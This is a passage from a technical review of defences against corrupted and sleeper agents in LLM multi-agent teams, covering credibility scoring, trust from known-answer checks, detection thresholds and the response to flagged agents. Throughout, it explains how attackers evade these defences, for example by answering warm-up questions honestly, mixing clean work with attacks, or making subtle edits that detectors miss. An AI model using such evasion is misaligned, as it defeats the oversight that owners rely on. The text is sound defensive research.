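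In the earlier vote, three corrupted agents outnumber two honest ones. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for a tie or an empty team, each honest agent has a Shapley value of 0.6 and each corrupted agent about −0.73. The five values add up to −1, the full team's reward. After the division, the contributions are −0.6 for each honest agent and about 0.73 for each corrupted one. Multiplying by the reward of −1 restores the original signs, so the honest agents gain credibility even though the team failed.

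A judge model can't produce this result, because its instructions limit contributions to between 0 and 1. Under the formula, an honest agent's score at best stays the same when the team fails.

In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, however, honest agents gained credibility after the team failed. The team answered C when the right answer was B. A judge gave the two honest agents a contribution of 0, and their credibility scores rose by about 2%. The printed scores fit a learning rate of about 0.1 followed by a rescaling that keeps the team's total nearly constant, but the paper does not describe the rescaling. This step is sensible because it lets an agent gain credibility if it contributed less than average to a failure.

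The judge's division of blame among the other three agents is harder to defend. One of them answered C at every stage but received a contribution of only 0.2, while another never answered C and received 0.4. The paper presents the example as a success because the honest agents escaped a penalty, but the agent that always answered C was corrupted, and it kept the highest trust score in the team, 0.51.

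### Results with three corrupted agents out of five

The main tests used teams of two honest and three corrupted agents. The corrupted agents were prompted to make a mistake and explain it plausibly. The agents and the coordinator all ran on small models released in 2023 and 2024. The judge was a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, and it also received a reference solution for the mathematics tasks.

The agents communicated either over six randomly drawn links or along a chain that put the most credible agents first. The table shows accuracy with credibility scores and, in brackets, the gain in percentage points over the same kind of coordinator without the scores.

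| Model and topology | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | School maths and statistics (MMLU) | Harder maths (MATH) | Open-ended research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, random links | 47.5% (+8) | 35.5% (+15) | 40.0% (+7) | 52.0% (+51) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chain | 43.0% (+20) | 44.0% (+16) | 32.0% (+15) | 84.0% (+20) |
| Mistral 7B, random links | 12.0% (+6) | 21.0% (+9) | 11.5% (+5.5) | 86.0% (+14) |
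| Mistral 7B, chain | 13.0% (+11) | 32.0% (+6) | 8.0% (+6) | 77.0% (−7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random links | 75.5% (+10.5) | 43.0% (+25.5) | 65.0% (not given) | 59.0% (+17) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chain | 60.0% (+10) | 52.0% (+10) | 59.8% (+9) | 90.0% (+5) |

The scores helped in 22 of the 23 comparisons, with a median gain of 10 points. Ebrahimi and colleagues summarise the gains as 6 to 30 points, but their results range from a loss of 7 to a gain of 51. The gain of 51 is due more to a low baseline than to the defence, because it implies that the coordinator reached only 1% without scores, while the same model reached 64% without them in the chain.

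Agents sometimes did better without communicating than with either topology. With Llama 3.2 on grade-school maths, agents that never read each other's answers reached 57.6%, of which credibility weights accounted for 3.6 points. This test also chose the final answer differently, by its closeness to the weighted average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of communication. But corrupted agents can't persuade others without communicating, so the weights have less damage to undo.

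A plain majority vote did better than the credibility scores on grade-school maths, even though most of the agents were corrupted. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in judging contributions to long calculations, which can give an adversary too much weight. They also found that corrupted agents sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion.

The type of question may matter too. If three agents each invent a mistake in a calculation, they may arrive at three different numbers, and two agents that give the right answer would then win the vote. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the wrong answers are much more likely to coincide. The credibility scores came first on the multiple-choice questions, and majority voting came second.

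The tests also varied the number of corrupted agents from one to four on those multiple-choice questions. Accuracy with credibility scores stayed within 2 points of 31%, while the other methods never exceeded 24%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the defended team did only slightly better than chance. Ebrahimi and colleagues take the stable accuracy as a promising sign for larger teams. It may instead mean that the agents were too weak for these questions, since a team with four honest agents did about as well as a team with one. In that case, an attacker had little accuracy to take away.

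As communication links were added, accuracy stopped improving at six links and fell noticeably beyond seven. Extra links also lengthen the log, and once it exceeds the judge's limit, another program has to shorten it. Shortening can remove the exchange that would show who persuaded whom.

Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that these corrupted agents were fairly easy to influence. A model trained to deceive might be harder to influence. Both attackers and defenders also now have far stronger models than those in the tests.

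### How much depends on the judge

The judge provides both the reward and the contributions, so its mistakes enter the update twice. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as judge reduced the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on grade-school maths by 54%. The paper does not specify whether this is a relative loss or percentage points, so accuracy fell from 75.5% to either about 35% or 21.5%. The smaller judge sometimes returned malformed output, such as two contributions for a team of five, which made the agents' scores fluctuate widely.

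GPT-4o mini was bad at judging code. It received a reference solution and tests for each programming problem, but it often gave full marks to programs that didn't work. On a sample of 50 problems, the team with credibility scores solved 16% in the chain and 12% with random links, while a single Llama agent solved 32% before any communication. Running the tests on the program, instead of asking a model to read them, would probably have given a much better reward.

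Ebrahimi and colleagues also point out that if a stronger judge can grade the team's answers reliably, it may be better to give that judge the task and do without the team. This objection is weaker when grading is much easier than solving, as it is when the judge has a reference solution or can run a program. It is strongest for tasks without either aid, where the credibility scores would also be hardest to replace with a simple check.

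The evidence that the judge measures contribution accurately is also thin. The paper argues that credibility scores based on the judge's contribution estimates closely approximate those based on Shapley values, but it supports this by comparing how the scores developed in different settings. The Shapley scores came from agents that did not communicate, and the judge's scores came from agents that did. A direct test would apply both methods to the same runs and compare the results for each agent.

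### Trust from questions with known answers

A defence can measure each agent's own reliability without attributing the team's answer. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), the system's owner asks some questions whose answers the owner already knows, and records each agent's answer before that agent hears from the others. The owner therefore doesn't have to work out who influenced whom.

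They tried two ways of collecting this evidence. In the warm-up version, the agents first answer ten questions with known answers. Each agent's trust is then fixed at the square of its accuracy, so 80% correct gives a trust of 0.64. In the sparse version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner checks a random 20% of the questions during normal work. Each check moves an agent's trust up or down.

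The owner attaches the sender's trust score to every message and tells the agents to favour trusted peers. The scores take effect during the discussion, before the attacker has changed any other agent's answer. In the system described above, a low score mainly reduces how much an agent's answer counts at the end.

A model of opinion change from sociology, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, shows why this timing could help. In this model, an agent's belief is a mixture of its original belief, its current one, and a trust-weighted average of its peers' beliefs. Suppose one attacker never changes its mind and nobody else initially believes its answer. In a fully connected team, the honest agents' belief in that answer eventually settles at

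ψ*w* ÷ [1 − ψ(1 − *w*)]

where *w* is the share of trust that goes to the attacker, and ψ, between 0 and 1, is how open the honest agents are to their peers. With ψ = 0.8, cutting *w* from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the belief from 0.44 to 0.17. If the attacker sits at the centre of a star, the others hear from nobody else. It then has all of their trust by default, and relative weights make no difference.

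The model explained 85 to 98% of the variation in the beliefs that real agents reported over ten rounds. But Abedini and colleagues fitted it afterwards to describe those beliefs. The agents themselves only read the trust figures in their prompts and decided what to do with them.

The experiments used 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool. An attack counted as a success each time an honest agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. The success rates below are averages over a fully connected team and two star-shaped ones, each with one attacker.

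| Attacker | Defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | None | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Always wrong | Sparse checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Always wrong | Warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Honest in warm-up | Warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Honest in warm-up | Warm-up and sparse checks | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

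The warm-up worked well with every model against an attacker that always defends a wrong answer. This is an easy case because such an attacker gets every warm-up question wrong. The sparse checks also helped with four of the models but made MiniMax more vulnerable, and the paper doesn't explain why.

An attacker that answers the warm-up questions correctly does far more damage than an ordinary attacker facing no defence, because the defence then tells the honest agents to trust it. With GPT-OSS, its success rate was 95%, compared with 9% for the ordinary attacker without a defence.

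The trust figures don't fully explain this. In a fully connected team of six, each honest agent hears from four honest peers, and a perfect warm-up record gives the attacker a trust of 1. If the honest agents got more than half of the warm-up questions right, those four peers have a combined trust of more than 4 × 0.5² = 1 and should outweigh the attacker. A 95% average over the three topologies means the rate was at least 85% in the fully connected one. So either the honest agents did poorly in the warm-up, or they followed the most trusted peer instead of adding up the trust behind each answer, as their prompt told them to.

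Continuing to check answers after the warm-up repaired much of the damage, but with GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS and MiniMax, the attacker still did better than an ordinary attacker facing no defence. Part of the reason may be the delay before an agent loses trust. If each failed check cuts an agent's trust by 40%, the paper's rate without smoothing, three failures lower it from 1 to 0.22. With one question in five checked, that takes about fifteen questions.

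The success rates cover only questions that the honest agents answer correctly without an attacker, so they don't measure whether the trust figures make a team with no attacker perform worse, for example by silencing an honest agent that was unlucky in the warm-up.

Agents could also learn for themselves which peers to trust. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tests whether models can identify the most reliable of four peers from past interactions. It reports that most models succeeded more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, the strongest models stayed above 85%, but two small models identified the right peer only 40 to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A team of small models would probably still need someone else to track each agent's reliability.

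### Agents that turn harmful later

A sleeper agent behaves well until a particular trigger appears. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to defend against such agents by continually updating trust, without needing known answers. It checks whether the instructions that agents send each other are harmful, rather than whether an answer is right.

A small model screens every instruction and lets through those that are clearly harmless. The rest go to a jury of other agents with high trust and relevant roles. Each juror estimates the risk and its own confidence, and votes to block if the risk is above 0.85. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust times its confidence.

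The outcome then changes the sender's trust:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

A safe instruction adds 1 to α, while an unsafe one adds a much larger penalty to β. Both amounts are greater for critical tasks. When an agent's trust falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but none of its memory. This can undo the effect of a poisoned memory, but the copy may inherit the problem if the attacker has altered the model or the role prompt.

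Li and colleagues don't give the size of the penalty. If it is 10, and α starts at 1 and β at 0, an agent that attacks on every second instruction is excluded after its first attack, when its trust falls to 2/12 = 0.17. Under the credibility formula, an attacker with the same pattern had a score of 0.42 after 100 tasks.

A sleeper agent with a long clean record can attack more times before it loses trust. After 20 safe instructions, it takes five attacks in a row to bring its trust below 0.3, and after 100 it takes 24. An agent that attacks on every sixth instruction would never fall below the threshold, because its trust settles at 5/15 = 0.33. A larger penalty would catch it, but would also remove honest agents after fewer false accusations.

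The tests included five ordinary programming problems for every malicious request, and used four frameworks for building multi-agent systems and five models. The results below are averages. A false positive here is a harmless task that the defence flags.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | not applicable |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
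| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an existing defence that checks each interaction separately, blocked 48.7% of attacks. The comparison with immediate isolation is more informative because it shows the benefit of tracking an agent's score over time before isolating it. DynaTrust blocked nearly as many attacks as immediate isolation and completed far more of the harmless tasks.

Without the trust history, the screening model and jury still blocked about 80% of attacks on average, with a false positive rate of 6.6%. Adding the history raised the blocking rate by about 12 percentage points and removed roughly two-thirds of the false positives. Much of the protection therefore came from judging instructions one at a time, which works best when the harm is visible in the text. A polite, plausible but wrong calculation sent to other agents might never reach the jury.

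In a longer test with 20 attacks over 100 turns, the system did not isolate the sleeper agent until turn 69. The jury could still block individual instructions before then, so the delay matters mainly for attacks it failed to recognise. The jury consists of agents from the same system, and Li and colleagues note that the method assumes most of them are honest.

Other systems show the same advantage for attackers that mix honest work with harm. In a test in *DART* (2026), one attacker's reputation fell from 0.50 to 0.06 within two rounds, and the system removed that attacker in round 32. Two attackers that sometimes worked honestly lasted until rounds 41 and 50. The task success rate dropped to 87.6% during the attack and recovered to 99.8% after all three attackers were gone.

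*MiniRep* (2026) tests its method against seven types of attack, including one in which agents build a reputation before attacking. With ten agents running on different models, the method did better than every method it was compared with in all 28 attack conditions on a mathematics benchmark. Three of those other methods were established reputation systems developed for people or computer networks, so part of the gain may come from fitting the new method to debates between language models.

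### A single score for different kinds of work

An attacker can also misbehave only on certain subjects. It might answer the warm-up questions and routine tasks correctly, then interfere only with payments. Abedini and colleagues recognise that their warm-up would miss an attack on decisions its questions do not cover.

Keeping a separate score for each skill would limit how far trust earned on one kind of task carries over to another. It would also suit honest agents, which are rarely equally good at everything. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) gives an example in which phone tasks, payments and a music service each have a different best agent. A single score could penalise an honest specialist for failing at tasks it should never have been given.

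But according to the paper, separate scores aren't always better, because they divide the same record into smaller pieces. If an owner checks 20 answers spread evenly over ten skills, each skill gets only two checks, and an attacker that spoils half of its payment tasks has a one-in-four chance of passing both.

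## From a score to an action

The system's owner has to decide how abnormal an agent's score must be before the defence responds. The response can be mild, such as giving the agent's vote less weight, or drastic, such as removing the agent.

### Choosing the threshold

Backward Propagation Detection flags an agent when its score lies far enough from the other agents' scores. Wu and colleagues compared three thresholds using GPT-4o:

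| Threshold | Detection rate | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 96% | 84% |
| 1.5 | about 92% | 87% |
| 1.7 | 47% | 82% |

The lowest threshold caught the most attackers but led to worse answers than the middle one, because it also cut off useful messages from honest agents. The highest threshold let more than half of the attackers through.

The steep drop between 1.5 and 1.7 implies that about 45% of the attackers had deviations in that range. In the earlier worked cases, an attacker that persuaded at most one agent had a deviation above 1.8. The real scores must be noisier than in those cases, perhaps because neutral marks pull them towards zero. With so many attackers just above the threshold, a small change in the tasks or models could lower the detection rate a lot. Wu and colleagues chose 1.5 from these results and leave adaptive thresholds for future work.

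The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, measured this with pairs of agents. One agent drafted an answer, and a second, which had all the evidence it needed, read the draft and gave the final answer. Removing the draft raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 percentage points on questions where the draft was wrong, and lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points on questions where the draft was right.

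From these figures they calculated a break-even precision, the share of flags that must be correct for removal to do more good than harm:

break-even precision = loss from removing a right message ÷ (that loss + gain from removing a wrong message)

For a task that involved writing database queries, deletion breaks even when about 21 ÷ (21 + 10.9), or 66%, of the deleted drafts are wrong. For questions that combine facts from several articles, the threshold is about 94%, because removing a wrong draft gained only 1.7 points, but this figure is rough because the test had only 16 wrong drafts. On the database task, 61% of the drafts were wrong, so deleting every draft would have come close to breaking even. These were honest mistakes, however. If a message designed to mislead does more damage, a defence can tolerate more false alarms.

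### Why most alarms may be false

Precision also depends on how common corruption is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain a corrupted agent. A defence with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 90 of those 100 runs and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged runs, about 15%, would contain a corrupted agent.

Now add a second check with the same error rates, and act only if both checks raise an alarm:

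| Defence | Corrupted runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Share of flagged runs with a corrupted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| One check with perfect detection | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Two independent checks | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Two checks that share half of their false alarms | 81 | about 248 | 25% |

Catching every corrupted run barely helps, because nearly all the errors are clean runs that get flagged. A second independent check helps a great deal, although the defence then misses 19 corrupted runs instead of 10. The second check only has to examine the 585 flagged runs, so it can take much more work per run than the first.

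Most of the benefit disappears if the two checks make the same mistakes. In the last row, half of the clean runs that wrongly trigger the first check also trigger the second. Two judge models that read the same log could easily overlap this much. A better second check would use different evidence, such as a rerun without the suspected agent or a question with a known answer.

A false alarm rate is also lower when measured per agent than per run. If a defence wrongly flags each honest agent 1% of the time, independently, it raises a false alarm in 4.9% of clean runs with five agents. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) is one of the few papers to report such a rate, which was below 7.1% of healthy agents. In its test, 70% of 800 agents carried malicious images, so most alarms would have been right. By the same calculation, a 7.1% rate per agent would cause a false alarm in about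 31% of clean runs with five agents.

When attacks are rare, a single alarm is therefore a good reason to check an agent further, or to take a step that does little harm if the agent turns out to be honest, but a poor reason to remove it.

### Comparing the actions

| Action | Case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the agent's weight | Easy to reverse, and a mistake costs little | The agent can still persuade others |
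| Exclude its vote | It can no longer tip a close vote | The agents it has persuaded still vote |
| Cut its outgoing messages | It can't persuade anyone else | The team loses its useful messages too |
| Replace its model and keep its role | The team keeps its structure | A malicious prompt stays in place |
| Correct its messages | The team keeps the parts that are true | Someone has to know what is true |
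| Re-run the task | Persuaded agents can start afresh | It takes another run and can't undo a payment or an email |

Lowering an agent's weight often doesn't change the current answer. Suppose a corrupted agent argues for C and persuades two of the four honest agents, so that C beats B by three votes to two. The two persuaded agents cancel out the two votes for B, so C wins as long as the corrupted agent has any weight, and excluding its vote only produces a tie.

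A weight can have more effect if the other agents see it during the discussion, but only if they take it into account. The trust figures that Abedini and colleagues attached to messages usually helped. But Gong and colleagues relabelled the draft as unverified output from a tool and found no significant change in how often the second agent abandoned a right answer. Telling the second agent to prioritise its own evidence did not help either.

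Cutting an agent's messages prevents further persuasion, but any agent that has already read them must answer again without them. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives every agent its own detector, which ranks the agents it hears from and drops the lowest-ranked. The paper reports nearly 100% detection within two rounds of debate and a recovery to 95% of the system's accuracy. But a rule that always drops a fixed number of agents will drop honest ones when there is no attacker. In a chain, cutting off a middle agent also separates the agents before it from those after it.

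Correcting suspects' messages can work much better than excluding their votes. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, tested both in teams of five agents, two of them corrupted. Averaged over three question sets and three models, the success rate under independent attacks was 35.7% without a defence. Excluding suspects' votes raised it to 47.4%, correcting their messages sentence by sentence raised it to 64.8%, and doing both raised it to 70.0%. The full defence used about twice as many tokens as the undefended team.

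The correction has to be right, though. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, telling the second agent exactly where the draft went wrong helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help. A model that can reliably correct every message might also be able to do the task by itself.

Re-running only the flagged tasks adds fairly few runs. In the base-rate example, it would add 585 to the original 10,000, or about 6%. The new run should leave out the suspected agent or replace it with a clean one, since the same attacker could otherwise spoil it again. Using a different model for the agent that received the bad message can also help. On questions with a wrong draft, Gong and colleagues gained another 10.9 to 24.1 points by switching models after removing the draft, though much of that gain depended on how capable the new model was.

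### Why an orchestrator cannot simply be removed

Without an orchestrator, the other agents may have nothing to work on and no way to deliver a result. *Agents that Matter* notes that removing an orchestrator, or a router that decides which agent gets each request, can stop a system from running at all. If the defence automatically removes any agent it flags, an attacker could shut the team down by getting an honest orchestrator flagged.

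Replacing the orchestrator's model preserves its role and its links to the other agents, so the team can keep running. The owner should also restore the orchestrator's prompt from a trusted copy and clear its memory, in case the attacker has altered either.

*Agents that Matter* gives other reasons to prefer replacement when an agent has a necessary role. In a medical team, replacing the models of three agents raised the ethics score by 4 points without lowering diagnostic accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. But replacing many agents can also make a team perform worse and use more tokens. On programming problems, the success rate was 68.25% after one replacement and 57.75% after four, and by then the team was using about 1.5 times as many tokens. A defence that replaces every mildly suspected agent could therefore do more harm than the attacker.

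### Masking malicious models

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, tested what happens when an outside supervisor disables suspicious models. They first made malicious models in four ways:

- They added a harmful prompt.
- They altered the model's internal activations while it was running, a technique called activation steering.
- They fine-tuned the model on wrong or unsafe answers.
- They trained the model by reinforcement learning with the reward reversed, so that bad answers scored highest.

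The study usually added one malicious model to a team of five honest ones, all based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The models worked together in one of four ways. In routing, the system picks one model to answer each question. In text-based collaboration, models debate or give each other feedback. A third method combines the models' predictions for each next word, and a fourth merges their parameters into a single model. The study tested two versions of each method on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and following instructions.

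Adding the malicious model lowered average performance across these systems by 7.12% on reasoning and 7.94% on safety. Routing had the largest average drop, at 13.8%, with a worst case of about 35%. This makes sense because a malicious model writes the whole answer whenever the router picks it. The worst average drops in the text-based systems were 4.79% for debate and 7.08% for feedback. Systems that average the models' predictions showed no overall drop, since each model has little influence on the result.

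The damage also depended on how the model was made malicious. Malicious prompts, which many other studies rely on, lowered performance in routing systems by only 3.24% on average. Reinforcement learning lowered it by 12.29%, and activation steering did the most damage. An evaluation that uses only malicious prompts may therefore overstate how well a defence works.

Yang and colleagues then tested defences for the routing and text-based systems against the two most harmful kinds of model. In some tests, the team defended itself by having its members vote on whom to exclude, or by sometimes using the router's second choice. In others, an outside supervisor scored the models' first answers and disabled those with the lowest scores. The supervisor was either a judge model or a reward model, which is trained to score answers by quality. These are the results for activation steering on CocoNot,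 a safety test of whether models decline requests they shouldn't fulfil:

| System | No malicious model | Malicious model, no defence | Team defends itself | Judge model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router based on a language model | 56.8% | 41.0% | 42.4% | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| Router based on a graph | 61.3% | 16.8% | 49.0% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| Debate | 29.8% | 20.0% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 37.3% |
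| Feedback | 29.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% | 30.4% | 29.1% |

Across all the tests, the defences restored performance to an average of 95.31% of its original level, and outside supervisors alone restored it to 96.8%. On CocoNot, the average was about 89% and the worst case was about 75%.

These percentages make the defences look somewhat better than they are, because they give performance as a share of the original level, not the share of the loss that was recovered. For example, reinforcement learning reduced one router's CocoNot score from 56.8% to 36.8%, and the reward model brought it back to 54.1%. That is 95% of the original score, but only about 87% of the loss was recovered. In the debate system, where the worst average drop was 4.79%, the team kept more than 95% of its performance with no defence.

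Disabling the lowest-scoring models may also have removed weak honest ones. In the feedback system, the success rate on a programming test was 64.3% without a malicious model, 56.4% with a steered one, and 87.9% when the judge disabled models. Removing the attacker can't explain the whole increase, because the final rate was far above the rate without an attacker. Running the same judge on a team with no malicious model would show how much of the improvement comes from selecting better answers.

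### Honest agents that look guilty

Detectors sometimes flag honest agents that believed an attacker. Wu and colleagues found this when they gave attackers detailed information about the scoring system. Average detection fell to 81 or 82%, but answer accuracy fell by only 2 or 3 points. They attribute the difference to cases where the defence missed the attacker but isolated agents that were easily misled.

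Excluding the agents that were persuaded can protect the answer without removing the corrupted agent. Suppose agents 1 and 2 vote for B, the right answer, while agent 5, which is corrupted, votes for C and has persuaded agents 3 and 4 to do the same. C leads by three votes to two. If the defence excludes agents 3 and 4, B wins by two votes to one, but agent 5 is still in the team and can try to persuade another agent on the next task. An owner who inspects the prompts of agents 3 and 4 will find nothing malicious in them.

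The log may not help much, because misled agents often repeat the attacker's exact claim. Gong and colleagues examined 82 cases in which the second agent changed a right answer to a wrong one after reading the draft. In 77 of them, it adopted the draft's wrong answer. In a separate sample of reasoning records, agents often cited the correct evidence and still followed the wrong draft. Someone reading the log could think such an agent was deliberately ignoring the evidence.

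The opposite mistake is to remove the attacker but ignore the agents it has misled, which *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls infected. The paper compared a defence that dealt only with attackers to one that also dealt with infected agents. By the third round, the attack success rate was 11% higher under the attacker-only defence when the attacker had planted false memories, and 30% higher when it had misused tools.

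Their system therefore uses a trained classifier to estimate whether each agent is an attacker or infected, partly from which agents it communicates with, since an infection must have come from a neighbour. The system replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least likely to be an attacker, and corrects the replies of infected agents. With GPT-4o-mini and planted memories, this reduced the attack success rate from 38.3% to 6.1%, compared with 18.0% for G-Safeguard. The copy preserves the links between agents but may not have the skills of the agent it replaces. Training the classifier also requires labelled examples of attacks.

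A simpler way to tell the groups apart would be to restart each suspect and ask it the same question without messages from the others. An agent that had only been misled would often return to its own answer, while an attacker with a malicious prompt would probably keep arguing for the wrong one. But an attacker that recognises the test can answer correctly, as the attackers in Abedini and colleagues' experiments did during the warm-up.

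## Corruption too small or too well hidden to stand out

All of these responses depend on an agent having an abnormal score. Corruption is subtle when its harm is small, rare or disguised enough to look like ordinary variation among honest agents. An attacker that spoils only certain kinds of task, or waits before it attacks, can hide behind a good record. But even an agent that slightly damages all of its work from the first task on can be very hard to find.

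### How many runs it takes to detect a small effect

Suppose a team succeeds at 80% of its tasks without a certain agent and at 70% with it. To discover this by removal, the owner has to run the team many times in both conditions and compare the success rates. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each condition:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

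Here *p* and *q* are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. For 80% and 70%, the formula gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

If the agent lowers success only from 80% to 77%, it gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.177) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,900

The increase comes mainly from the squared difference at the end, since an effect a third as large needs roughly nine times as many runs. The last column below is for an owner who doesn't know which of five agents to suspect and so has to test the full team and each of the five teams with one agent missing.

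| Success without the agent | Success with it | Runs in each condition | Runs to test all five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 290 | 1,740 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 | 6,540 |
| 80% | 77% | 2,900 | 17,600 |
| 80% | 79% | 25,600 | 153,000 |

*Agents that Matter* estimated each agent's effect from three runs of 100 tasks, or 300 attempts per team. That is about enough to detect a 10-point drop, but detecting a 3-point drop would take ten times as many attempts. Each attempt at its research questions cost just under a dollar, so testing five agents for a 3-point effect on them would cost roughly $15,000.

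The comparison is only approximate. Three attempts at one task provide less information than attempts at three different tasks. But giving both teams the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because a hard task is usually hard for both. If only 10% of tasks had a different outcome with and without the agent, about 860 tasks would be enough to detect the 3-point drop. Testing five suspects at once requires more runs, because each test can raise a false alarm. Limiting that risk to 1% per agent instead of 5% raises the requirement from 2,900 runs to about 4,400.

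A 3-point effect is also typical of honest agents. The median Shapley effect of removing an agent in that study was 2.6 percentage points, usually a loss. In repeat tests with other models, removing the agent that leave-one-out ranked as most worth removing raised success in 83% of settings, by 6.4 points on average. In the office-task teams with an orchestrator, the gain was about 15 points. All of these agents were honest, so even an owner who does enough runs to prove that an agent does harm has not shown that anyone corrupted it.

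Attributing failures one at a time needs less data, in principle. Suppose the team with the corrupted agent fails at 230 of 1,000 tasks. The corrupted agent caused 30 of those failures deliberately, and the other 200 were honest mistakes, 40 by each of the five agents, including the corrupted one. A perfect judge would attribute 70 failures to the corrupted agent and 40 to each of the others, a gap too large to be chance. But if the judge names the right agent only 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, the counts become 58 and 43, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. An honest agent with a difficult job could also have the highest count.

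A small effect still matters if the team does a lot of work. A 3-point drop over 100,000 tasks is 3,000 spoiled results.

### Slightly altered copies of honest messages

An attacker can also do a lot of damage while sounding like the other agents. Wu and colleagues tested Backward Propagation Detection on five kinds of attack, none of which used knowledge of the defence. In the default attack, the attacker argues openly for a wrong answer. The table shows how often their method and G-Safeguard identified the attacker in the other four.

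| What the attacker does | Backward Propagation Detection, flat team | G-Safeguard, flat team | Backward Propagation Detection, hierarchical team | G-Safeguard, hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs a second-best answer | 92% | 87% | 93% | 86% |
| Deliberately misreads the question | 93% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| Claims that a harmless question is dangerous | 94% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Copies other agents' messages with small changes of meaning | 95% | 83% | 94% | 81% |

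Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. In the hierarchical team, the two methods tied at 89% on the default attack, but Backward Propagation Detection had reached 93.3% on the same kind of attack in the main tests. If one method's rate can vary by 4 points between tests, a lead of 1 or 2 points is weak evidence.

The gap of 12 or 13 points on altered copies is much more convincing. It grew to 20 points in a hierarchical team whose links changed during the test, where G-Safeguard's rate fell to 74%. Altered copies were the most damaging of the five attacks, lowering the flat team's accuracy from 90% to 74%. G-Safeguard raised it to 81%, and Backward Propagation Detection restored it to 90%.

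The difference comes largely from what the two methods measure. *G-Safeguard* (2025) first turns each agent's past messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar wording and subject matter usually have similar embeddings. It also embeds the messages between each pair of agents, then builds a graph with the agents as dots and their messages to each other as arrows. The trained classifier, a neural network, combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours.

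If an attacker copies agent 1's reasoning but changes one step so that it ends at C instead of B, most of the text stays the same and its embedding may barely change. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) found that embedding-based detectors become unreliable when the embeddings of harmful and honest messages are close together.

Backward Propagation Detection scores the receivers' reactions instead of comparing texts. An honest agent that still believes B will reject a message recommending C, even if the wording closely follows agent 1's, and the method scores that rejection as −1. Much of the detection therefore depends on honest agents reading the argument and noticing that its conclusion is wrong.

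Results from the simpler version without the backward pass support this explanation. It still found 88% of these attackers in the flat team and 85% in the hierarchical one, outperforming G-Safeguard in both.

However, the attacker in all these tests still pushes for something the other agents can recognise as wrong. On an exam question, it has to steer the team towards a wrong option or a refusal to answer. That gives honest agents a reason to disagree, and the log records it when they do. If five agents write a market report together, a corrupted one could instead choose accurate facts that all favour the same supplier. The others may approve every paragraph. Every agent would then have a total of +1 and a deviation of 0, so no threshold could separate the corrupted agent from the rest.

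### Harm to something nobody measures

Removal tests have the same weakness, because they detect only changes in the score the owner chose. *Agents that Matter* shows how much this choice can affect an audit of MDTeamGPT, a system whose agents play the staff of a medical consultation. A Primary Care Doctor assigns each case to specialists, who discuss it over several rounds while a Lead Physician summarises. One reviewer stores the reasoning for later cases, and a Safety and Ethics Reviewer filters the final advice.

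The agents ran on GPT-5-mini. The researchers replaced the model behind one agent at a time with Qwen 3.5 (27B) and measured the effect on two goals, diagnosis and ethics. They tested diagnosis with 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and ethics with 100 multiple-choice and 100 open-ended questions. A judge model marked the open-ended answers against reference answers.

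The agents' ranking on diagnostic accuracy was nearly the reverse of their ranking on ethics. Replacing the Safety and Ethics Reviewer's model lowered diagnostic accuracy by only 1 percentage point but the ethics score by 8. Replacing the Specialist's model lowered diagnostic accuracy slightly and raised the ethics score by 6 points, the largest improvement of any replacement.

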